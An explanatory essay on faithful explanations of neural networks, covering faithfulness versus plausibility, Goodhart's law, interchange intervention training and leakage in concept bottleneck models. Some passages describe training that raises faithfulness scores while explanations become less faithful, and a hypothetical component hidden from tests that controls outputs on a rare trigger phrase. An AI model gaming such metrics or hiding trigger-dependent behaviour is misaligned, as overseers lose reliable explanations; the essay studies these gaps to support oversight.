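# Building faithful explanations into AI models versus checking them afterwards

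## What a faithful explanation is, and two ways to get one

An explanation of a machine learning model is faithful when it accurately describes the process that produced the model's output. To get a faithful explanation, researchers can build or train a model so that a chosen explanation has to be true of it, or they can propose an explanation of a finished model and test it.

When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. If a user then asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a different method, found by examining the model's internal computation. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned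 to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The story about carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. The story about parallel pathways is faithful, at least for the part of the computation it covers, though Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. It is probably also less convincing to anyone who learned addition at school.

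In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

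Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

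### Activations and interventions

Testing an explanation properly means looking at the model's calculation. A neural network turns its input into numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives to make new ones for the next layer. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from doing what its developers want. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations.

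Anyone with access to a network can read its activations. It is harder to tell what they represent, and harder still to tell whether the network uses that information. Lyu and colleagues point out that a translation model's activations may contain a sentence's grammatical structure without the model relying on it to translate.

This is why much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some activations while the network is running and watches the output. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activations that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced these with activations representing California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. If the replacement activations come from running the same network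 on another input, the swap is called an interchange intervention.

### The dispute over models designed for explanation

Post-hoc explanations are produced for models that nobody designed with explanation in mind, and most use less invasive methods. A common kind is a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people in fields such as criminal justice and medicine should use models they can read instead of relying on post-hoc explanations.

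Part of Rudin's argument is that a simpler model used to explain another must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong cannot rely on it for any particular case.

Rudin also argues that a model can match another's outputs for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an imitation model could accurately reproduce these predictions using race, and a defendant could then be told, falsely, that the original prediction was due to being black.

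This second point seems stronger. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, but they conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation might be faithful enough to be useful for one task or one region of inputs. However often an explanation's outputs match the model's, though, the match doesn't show that both reach those outputs for the same reasons.

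Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs and, by Rudin's account, is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and number of past crimes. But her claim is strongest for tables of data whose columns are already meaningful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the post-hoc method LIME, argues that a linear model with five or ten features may suit some medical problems and is no use for text. Making a model interpretable in this way reduces its flexibility, accuracy or efficiency.

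LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. To test whether this helps, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. So a post-hoc explanation can expose a real flaw. It helped that the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what a correct explanation would look like, an advantage that people inspecting an unfamiliar model don't have.

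*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) criticizes both approaches. Companies mostly start from general-purpose models and think about explanation later, so they are left with post-hoc methods, which researchers keep finding to be unfaithful. Designing models for explanation has a poor record too, and the paper's main example is attention. In an older kind of language model, a network reads a sentence and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each word. An attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these vectors. The weights are visible, and researchers took a large weight to mean that the corresponding word mattered. But the network that produces the vectors is opaque, and it has already mixed information between words. The vector for "film" may carry most of what the model took from "terrible" two words earlier, so a large weight on that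 vector doesn't necessarily mean that "film" mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg had made the general point four years before that "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and it has to pass the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. It is less clear which tests those should be, as Lyu and colleagues find no agreed way to quantify faithfulness. Any such number also depends on the inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures. The first is how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. The second is how often a stated reason leads to the same prediction wherever it applies. For example, if one photograph is classified as savannah because it "contains a zebra", other photographs with zebras should be classified as savannah too. Both measures are averages over the inputs the system receives in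 use. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it may therefore score well in North America and badly in Australia, even though the model is the same.

### What "by construction" can mean

People call a model faithful by construction on at least three different grounds, and the grounds are worth very different amounts.

A model's architecture can make its output depend only on the explanation. In a small decision tree, the path from the root to a leaf is both the explanation and the calculation. A neural network can pass only a few selected words to its final stage, or only a list of human-named concepts, as a concept bottleneck does. This guarantee holds for every input, whatever weights the network learns. But the architecture doesn't ensure that each part of the explanation means what its label says, and it doesn't reveal why the network selected those words.

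A training loss can imply the property instead. Suppose that for each training input *x* the developers compute a mismatch *d*(*x*), never negative, between what the network does and what the explanation says it should do, and train the network to reduce the average. If the average reaches zero, every *d*(*x*) is zero, and the explanation holds exactly for everything the loss checked. In practice the average doesn't reach zero. If *d*(*x*) is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.1 means the explanation is wrong for a tenth of the training inputs, as in Rudin's example. Even an average of zero covers only the inputs and interventions used in the loss, so developers have to test whether the property holds for new ones.

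Training that only raises a faithfulness score is the weakest basis for calling an explanation faithful. One popular score is computed by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. A model might get the top score without its explanation being true, so this approach depends on how closely the score tracks faithfulness, and on whether it still does after the model has been trained to raise it.

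### Goodhart's law

The worry has a name. Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with a very simple model:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

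Here *G* is the goal (in this case, the explanation's actual faithfulness), *M* is the measure, and *ξ* is the error between them. If a developer keeps only the models with the highest *M* from a large pool of candidates, the effect on *G* depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

Suppose first that *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, which is a light-tailed case. Among candidates that score above a high threshold *m*, the average of *G* is then about *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)). If the variance of the error is a quarter of the goal's, this average is about 0.8*m*. About a fifth of the selected candidates' average score is then error, but stricter selection still increases the average of *G*.

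If the error instead follows a power law, its distribution has a heavy tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, an error ten times as large is only about 300 times as rare, while under a bell curve it could be rarer by a factor with dozens of zeros. A candidate with an extraordinary score is then far more likely to have an extraordinary error than an extraordinary *G*. As selection gets stricter, the average *G* of the selected candidates rises at first, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. For errors like these, they estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the candidates. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

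Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and add that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

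Many faithfulness scores are percentages, so their errors are bounded, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded measure prevents the catastrophe they describe. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore probably not the main risk for such scores. A link between the error and the goal matters more, because training can create one.

Selection takes the candidates as it finds them, errors included. Training changes the weights in whatever direction raises *M*, and it makes no difference to the arithmetic whether the gain comes from *G* or from *ξ*. Write ∇*G* and ∇*ξ* for the directions in which changing the weights raises each of them fastest. A small training step along ∇*M* = ∇*G* + ∇*ξ* changes the goal in proportion to

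|∇*G*|² + ∇*G* · ∇*ξ*

The first term always helps. The second is negative when the changes that increase the error also damage the goal. If this negative term outweighs the first, the step raises the score but makes the explanation less faithful.

Madsen and colleagues describe a real instance, which Jethani and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Developers trained two networks together, one to select the important part of the input and one to make the prediction from that part. The first network often learned to encode the prediction in its selection. For instance, it could pass on a comma for every favourable film review and a full stop for every hostile one. The second network would then predict very well from the selected text, as a faithfulness score might require, but the network meant to supply the explanation would have made the actual judgement.

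### Trained and held-out measures

Nobody can detect this from the score alone. If *M*₁ is the trained measure, which was used in the loss, then a rise in *M*₁ is the rise in *G* plus the rise in *ξ*₁, and nobody can observe the two parts separately. The score could rise by ten points whether the explanation has become more faithful or less faithful.

Testing on fresh inputs, the usual precaution in machine learning, doesn't help much here. It catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples (El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat such overfitting as itself a case of Goodhart's law), but the comma trick works just as well on reviews the network has never seen, so the score stays high. A different measure is needed, *M*₂ = *G* + *ξ*₂, which played no part in training and has different errors. Training did not directly reward a larger *ξ*₂, so if *M*₂ rises along with *M*₁, greater faithfulness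 is the most likely common cause. If *M*₁ rises while *M*₂ stays flat or drops, the gain was probably in *M*₁'s error.

This comparison is more informative the more the two measures differ. Two scores that both work by deleting words may share a weakness, and a model that has learned to exploit it will do well on both. A measure also stops being held out once someone acts on it. A developer who trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best *M*₂ is again selecting from a pool, which makes *M*₂ a target too.

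## Interchange intervention training: teaching a network to follow a given causal model

Researchers first used interchange interventions to test explanations of trained networks. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the test into a training method. A developer writes down how the network should compute its answers, and training pushes the network towards computing them that way.

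### An AND network, step by step

The paper's smallest example is a network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and should output true only if both inputs are true.

The developer first chooses a causal model. In a simple example, a variable *V*₁ copies the first input, a variable *V*₂ copies the second, and the output is true if *V*₁ and *V*₂ are both true. This is trivial as a program, but it specifies how the answer is computed, with the two inputs kept separate until the last step.

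Next comes the alignment map. The network has two internal units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the map pairs *V*₁ with *h*₁ and *V*₂ with *h*₂. For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ the network calculates

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1

and answers "true" if the output is above zero. When both inputs are true the output is 0.05, and on the other three inputs it is −0.45 or lower, so the network is right every time.

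But each unit also mixes in a little of the other unit's input, and an interchange intervention tests whether this matters. The developer runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of *h*₁. The developer then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces *h*₁ with the value from the source, and makes the matching swap in the causal model.

Suppose the base is (true, true) and the source is (true, false). The first input is true in both, so in the causal model the swap leaves the answer at "true". In the network, *h*₁ drops from 0.5 to 0.45 while *h*₂ stays at 0.55. The output is 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0, which isn't above zero, so the answer flips to "false". It flips because *h*₁ carries a trace of the second input that is absent from the causal model.

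Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two units to swap there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the causal model's on 6 of them, 3 for each unit, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. That is only 6.25 percentage points better than a network whose answers never changed under a swap, which would score 75% because only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer.

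In the last step, training, the developer treats the causal model's answer after a swap as the correct answer for the network after the same swap, and adjusts the weights in the usual way. In the AND network, a single update is enough, using the swap that combines *h*₁ = 0.45, from (true, false), with *h*₂ = 0.5, from (false, true). Before the update, this swap gives an output of −0.05, which should be positive. No ordinary input puts the two units in this state, so ordinary training would never have revealed the problem.

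The update raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012, the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, and the bias from −1 to −0.9488. It also slightly increases the output's weights on each unit. All 32 swaps now give the right answer, and the lowest output that should be positive is about 0.13. The two stray weights of 0.05 haven't changed, so each unit still responds slightly to the other's input, but no longer enough to change an answer.

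In larger networks, the correction passes through both the base run and the source run, because the swapped activations came from the source run. The weights below the swap therefore receive an adjustment from each. The network learns to store the right information in the chosen place and to use it.

### What zero loss guarantees

Write *C*(*b*, *s*) for the causal model's answer on base *b* when the variable *V* takes the value it has on source *s*. Write *N*(*b*, *s*) for the network's output on *b* when the activations paired with *V* take the values they have on *s*. The output is usually a list of scores, one for each possible answer, and a function *κ* picks the answer with the highest score. As far as *V* is concerned, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if

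*C*(*b*, *s*) = *κ*(*N*(*b*, *s*)) for every pair of inputs *b* and *s*.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this equation holds, including pairs in which base and source are the same input. Swapping an activation for itself does nothing, so on those pairs the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction*. A network that scores 100% must therefore also give the causal model's answer on every normal run.

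The training loss adds up the disagreement over all pairs:

*L* = Σ Loss(*C*(*b*, *s*), *N*(*b*, *s*))

The paper proves that zero loss implies causal abstraction if the loss on each pair is never negative and is zero only when the network's answer matches the causal model's. *L* = 0 then requires every pair's loss to be zero, so all the answers match.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the repaired AND network agrees with its causal model on all 32 swaps and still has a positive loss. This is fortunate, since the usual loss never reaches zero. In their three main experiments, Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, and that probability never quite reaches 1.

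A small average loss still limits how many swaps the network can get wrong. If it gets a swap wrong, some other answer is at least as probable as the right one. The right answer then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that swap is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of failed swaps therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by ln 2. With an average loss of 0.07, the network must get at least about 90% of the swaps right.

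All this applies to the pairs in the sum, and outside toy examples there are too many pairs to include them all. One of the paper's tasks has 500,000 training examples, so it has 250 billion ordered pairs. The researchers drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases, or about a million pairs. The loss also covers swaps of only one variable at a time. In the fuller theory, an exact abstraction must also hold when several variables are swapped at once, each taking its value from a different source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through an algorithm with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables. It has 6,561 swaps for each variable alone and 531,441 for both together.

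The test uses only swaps, although a researcher could set *h*₁ to any number. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the general theory leaves the choice of interventions open, and explains why swaps are preferable. Setting *h*₁ to an arbitrary number such as 0.3 corresponds to nothing in the causal model, but a value that the network produced on a real source input corresponds to the value of *V* on the same input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise finds it more natural, for neural networks, to consider only values that the model itself produces.

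The developer also has to fix the alignment map before training. Otherwise the result would mean little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that an unrestricted map can align any causal model with any network.

### Right answers with and without the intended structure

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, each with test examples that differ systematically from the training examples. In MNIST-PVR, each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, with 0 to 3 indicating the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The causal model reads the four digits and looks up the answer. The network is ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and the alignment map divides the output of an early layer into quadrants, one for each digit.

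The training images leave out some digit placements that the test images include. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3 in training.

The researchers added typed interventions, which swap activations between different positions. All four variables hold a digit, so the activations for a 2 in the top-left quadrant can replace those for the top-right quadrant, and the causal model still has a definite output.

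They compared the method with two alternatives that use the same causal model. Data augmentation cuts quadrants out of some images, pastes them into others, and labels the results with the causal model's answer. Multi-task training adjusts the network so that a simple classifier can read each digit from its quadrant.

| Training | Correct answers, test images | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
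|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| The same, without typed interventions | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task training | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The version without typed interventions has the best interchange accuracy in the table on training images, 99.47%, and the worst on test images. Without typed swaps, training never placed a 2 in the top-right quadrant, even in the form of activations, so training did not determine what the network would do with one. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy on training images would have trusted an explanation that was wrong for most swaps on the test images.

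Data augmentation does almost as well as the full method on this task. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from showing the network new combinations of digits, whether as images or as activations. Multi-task training does no better than standard training, so making the digits easy to read from the activations evidently did little to make the network use them as the causal model does.

The language task distinguishes more clearly between getting the right answers and having the intended structure. The network, a pretrained language model called BERT, must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first computes the relation between the two verb phrases ("happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread") and then uses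 it to compare the whole sentences. The alignment map assigns this relation to the activations at the first sentence's verb, in a layer the researchers choose.

When the relation was placed at the sixth layer or later, interchange intervention training brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. A network trained with data augmentation also answered perfectly, but its interchange accuracy was very low. Testing only the answers would not have distinguished the two networks, although the causal model explained only one of them well.

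The low score shows only that the augmented network doesn't keep the relation in that particular place. The network might compute the same relation somewhere else, since nothing in its training favored the place the researchers had in mind.

The third task, ReaSCAN, shows that the method can fall well short. A network reads a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and produces a sequence of moves on a grid. The best version combined interchange intervention and multi-task training. Its interchange accuracy was 75.34% when the commands combined sizes and shapes in new ways, against 35.57% for standard training. When the target lay in a direction that the network had never had to travel in training, its accuracy was only 11.79%, against 0% for standard training. That is too low for anyone to use the causal model to predict what the network would do.

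### Components outside the alignment map

The swaps in the training loss involve only activations included in the alignment map. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the remaining components can still affect the output, even when interchange accuracy is perfect.

They illustrate this with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three components, only one of which is in the alignment map. Suppose that the mapped component computes 3*x*, the other two compute *x* and 2 − *x*, and the network adds up all three. The total is 3*x* + 2 for every *x*. If the mapped component takes its value from source *s* while the network runs on base *b*, the output is

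3*s* + *b* + (2 − *b*) = 3*s* + 2

which is what the causal model predicts. Ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy are both 100%. But if the component that computes *x* takes its value from the source instead, the output is

3*b* + *s* + (2 − *b*) = 2*b* + *s* + 2

When *b* = 1 and *s* = 5, the swap changes the output from 5 to 9, even though this component has no role in the causal model.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, because the formal definition of causal abstraction allows some of the network's variables to have no counterpart in the causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call these variables "forgotten". But people would naturally take the causal model as a complete account of how the network gets its answers, and would then be surprised by the effects of deleting or retraining a component that supposedly does nothing.

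Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a second loss for components outside the map. If *U* is such a component, *N*ᵤ(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on *b* with *U* taken from *s*, and *y*(*b*) is the correct answer for *b*, the strictness loss is

*S* = Σ Loss(*y*(*b*), *N*ᵤ(*b*, *s*))

Swapping an unmapped component should not change the answer. Training alternates between this loss, the original interchange loss, and an ordinary loss on runs without a swap.

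They tested the idea on small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Each had to carry out one simple program, such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam words. (Because the resulting networks have known mechanisms, they can be used to test methods for finding circuits.) The researchers trained every network, with or without the strictness loss, to 100% interchange accuracy on validation data. In the networks trained without it, swapping a component outside the map still often changed the answer. In the 16 main networks trained with it, most of these swaps had no effect, and the component with the largest effect changed the answer only 9% of the time.

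Both trained measures, interchange accuracy and its strict counterpart, were now perfect on the validation data. Gupta and colleagues then applied measures they had held out of training, with mixed results. In one check, they set a component's activations to zero. For most programs, zeroing a component outside the map had little effect, but for a program that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median unmapped component changed the answer 75% of the time.

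A component that adds the same amount on every input could produce this result. It satisfies the strictness loss, which only requires that swapping the component makes no difference, but setting it to zero removes that amount. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be "entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

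Constant contributions can't explain everything, though. In another check, the researchers replaced all the unmapped components at once with their average activations. This should change nothing if the activations are constant, but accuracy fell to 52.5% on the program that compares tokens. It fell to zero on another program with numerical answers, although the standard there was strict, and 84% of the answers were within 0.25 of the original. Accuracy on the 14 classification programs ranged from 63% to 100%.

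Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many activations together may have disrupted the networks. The unmapped components may also have mattered jointly in a way that swapping them one at a time didn't reveal. To address this second possibility, the researchers later trained a further set of networks with a changed strictness loss, swapping a random half or so of the unmapped components together at each training step. This discourages what they call backup behaviour, in which the unswapped components compensate for the swapped one.

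Neither version covers inputs outside the task. The strictness loss stops unmapped components from having an effect only on the inputs that the developers sample, and they may do anything on others. For example, a component could have no effect on any training input but determine the answer whenever a certain rare phrase appears. It would add nothing to any of the three losses, and the network would score 100% on both trained measures. For overseers worried about hidden behaviour, this gap is much more serious than a constant contribution.

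### The need for a known causal model

Someone has to write the causal model before training starts, and the method does not reveal errors in that model. Esponera and Cinà (2025) ran into the consequences in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, one of the few attempts to use the method outside artificial tasks. They trained a network to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver, and the network had one module for each.

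Esponera and Cinà had to simplify the simulator to fit the method. They compressed its many time steps into one, which created circular dependencies between some variables, and then deleted the terms that caused them. This removed feedback between glucose and insulin that matters in real patients.

With this amended simulator, the method gave lower average errors than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes. The ranges of the results overlapped, and the sample was too small for a statistical test. With the original feedback terms restored, no network design improved on every error measure at every time. The best of these networks also had larger errors than some earlier models, though the comparison is rough because the test sets differed.

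The interchange loss never reached zero, but because each swap involves a particular variable, Esponera and Cinà could split the loss by module and see where the explanation was weakest. The loss was highest for glucose in the blood plasma, in the tissues and under the skin. An overseer could use such a breakdown, unlike a single overall score, to decide which parts of an explanation to trust.

All the patients, including those in the test set, were simulated, so the experiment could show that the network had come to resemble the simulator, but not that either accurately described human bodies. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model contains false assumptions, the method will train those into the network too. The explanation would then faithfully describe how the network computes its predictions, but the predictions would be wrong.

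Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, are also concerned that training will amplify biases in the causal model. Their causal models were safer because they concerned spelling. Many language models receive text in chunks of several letters and encode only incomplete information about which letters each chunk contains. Huang and colleagues reserved 16 numbers for each letter in the activations of T5, a small language model. They then trained the model with typed swaps, which replace the activations for one letter with those for another. In a task that reverses strings, "abc" should become "cba". If a swap replaces the activations for the "c" with those for the "d" in "def", the output should be "dba".

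The experiment also tested directly whether the activations represented the letters they were labeled with. For chunks absent from the training data, the researchers averaged the activations for each letter over many examples and wrote these averages into the reserved places. A version of the model that produced its output letter by letter then reversed 87.72% of the unfamiliar strings correctly, compared with 5.73% for the same model without the method. The reserved places therefore worked as letters even in combinations absent from training. A model that also processed its input letter by letter from the start reached 99.09%, so a different architecture was a simpler solution for this task.

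*CAuSE* (2025) uses the same loss to train a second model that explains, in ordinary language, the decisions of a finished classifier of images and text. The loss compares the two models' output probabilities after matching swaps, so training fits the explanation to the classifier instead of changing the classifier. The resulting explanation is post-hoc, but more constrained than one that only imitates the classifier's ordinary outputs.

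Other researchers have tried to do without a causal model written in advance. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the learner is not told how its parts work together and has to infer regularities from the effects of interventions. The paper presents this as a crucial difference from interchange intervention training, where the researcher supplies the structure. Tests of finished language models also often require a causal model written in advance. For example, the established method that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses for comparison requires an executable causal model and pairs of inputs whose answers after a swap are already known.

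A developer can write such a causal model in a few lines for reversing a string or looking up a digit, but nobody can yet write one for most of what people ask a general-purpose language model to do. Even in the experiment with BERT, the causal model had a single intermediate variable and described one artificial task, and the training did not specify how BERT should handle any other kind of text.

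## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

A developer who cannot write down a full causal model may still be able to list the concepts a prediction should depend on. A concept bottleneck model needs only that list, and it learns from data how to combine the concepts into an answer.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older version of this idea for modern neural networks. One network, *g*, turns an input such as a knee X-ray into a score for each concept, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. A second and much smaller network, *f*, calculates the label (here, the severity of arthritis) from those scores and nothing else:

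*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The training examples need concept labels as well as the right answers, and there are three ways to use them. Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and fits *f* to the true concepts, so *f* never receives *g*'s imperfect scores until the model is in use. Sequential training fits *g* first and then trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to reduce

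task loss + *λ* × concept loss

where a small *λ* lets *g* bend the concept scores if that improves the label.

Koh and colleagues tested all three training methods on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists had graded and a severity scale from 0 to 3. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for a standard network without concepts, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It reduced accuracy slightly when the task was to distinguish 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the independent model 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

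The main attraction is that a user can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that score, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with radiologists' values. Replacing two of the ten scores cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

They also tried using linear probes to read the concepts from the standard network after training. The average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. Training for the concepts evidently helps if a developer knows in advance which ones matter.

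### What the architecture guarantees

The grade depends only on the ten concept scores, so two X-rays with the same scores always get the same grade, no matter how unusual the X-rays are.

But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the score called "bone spurs" measures bone spurs. Low concept error on new images is evidence that it does, but weaker evidence than it seems. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that all training images of a species in the bird data share the same concept labels. A network could therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species and predicting the attributes that go with it. Its "black wings" score would then depend on the species it had recognised, even though the model formally predicts the species from that score.

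Koh and colleagues also found a warning sign in the X-ray task. When they set *λ* to 0.01, so that joint training put little weight on the concepts, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

### How a score carries more than its concept

Leakage is the usual explanation for such results. Suppose a model must identify four equally common animals, and its only concept is "has wings".

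| Animal | Has wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | No | 0.02 |
| Sparrow | Yes | 0.91 |
| Robin | Yes | 0.95 |
| Eagle | Yes | 0.99 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept prediction is correct every time. But the exact score also identifies the species, and *f* can learn to use that information. The score carries 2 bits of information about the species, compared with 0.81 bits for the true answer to "has wings?".

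Joint training strongly favours this arrangement. If all three birds scored 0.99, the average concept loss (using cross-entropy) would be about 0.013. With the scores in the table it is 0.044, so the leak adds 0.031. Without the leak, *f* could not distinguish the three birds, and its average task loss would be at least 0.82. With the leak, that loss can fall almost to zero. The leak would therefore lower the total loss even at *λ* = 1. At *λ* = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the increase in concept loss adds almost nothing to the total.

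Suppose a user looks at a sparrow, sees a wing score of 0.91 and confirms that the animal has wings. In their joint and sequential bird models, Koh and colleagues made such corrections by setting the score to its 95th percentile in the training data. That is 0.99 in this example, so the model would change its correct answer, sparrow, to eagle, even though the user's input was true.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. Sequential training doesn't optimize *g* to predict the label, but *g*'s predictions may still be more confident for some species than others, and *f* can learn to use the difference. Under independent training, *f* cannot learn this.

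### Sufficient and minimal scores

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss. A score is a sufficient representation of a concept if it contains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency, because it measures how well the score predicts the concept, and extra information need not make that prediction harder. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

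Their remedy is to predict in the other direction too, from the concept to the score. For each score *z*ⱼ and concept *c*ⱼ they add the penalty

*γ* × *D*(*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ))

Here *p* is the distribution of the score given the input, and *q* is its distribution given only the concept label. The score has a distribution because training adds random noise to it. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the penalty is zero, the whole image gives no more information about the score than the concept label does.

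For a yes-or-no concept, *q* is a bell curve centred on 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Both curves have a variance of 1, so the penalty for a winged animal whose score is centred on *μ* is *γ*(*μ* − 3)²/2. This penalty would pull a sparrow's score of 2.6 and an eagle's score of 3.4 towards 3, and the noise would blur any remaining difference.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant features off the concept list. They trained separate classifiers to predict these features, with and without access to the scores, and calculated how much of the remaining uncertainty the scores removed. They did not use this measure directly to train the bottleneck models. The table gives results for two image datasets. In MPI3D, the task is to name the shape of an object held by a robot arm. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs.

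| Model | Leakage, robot arm | Correct, robot arm | Leakage, photographs | Correct, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
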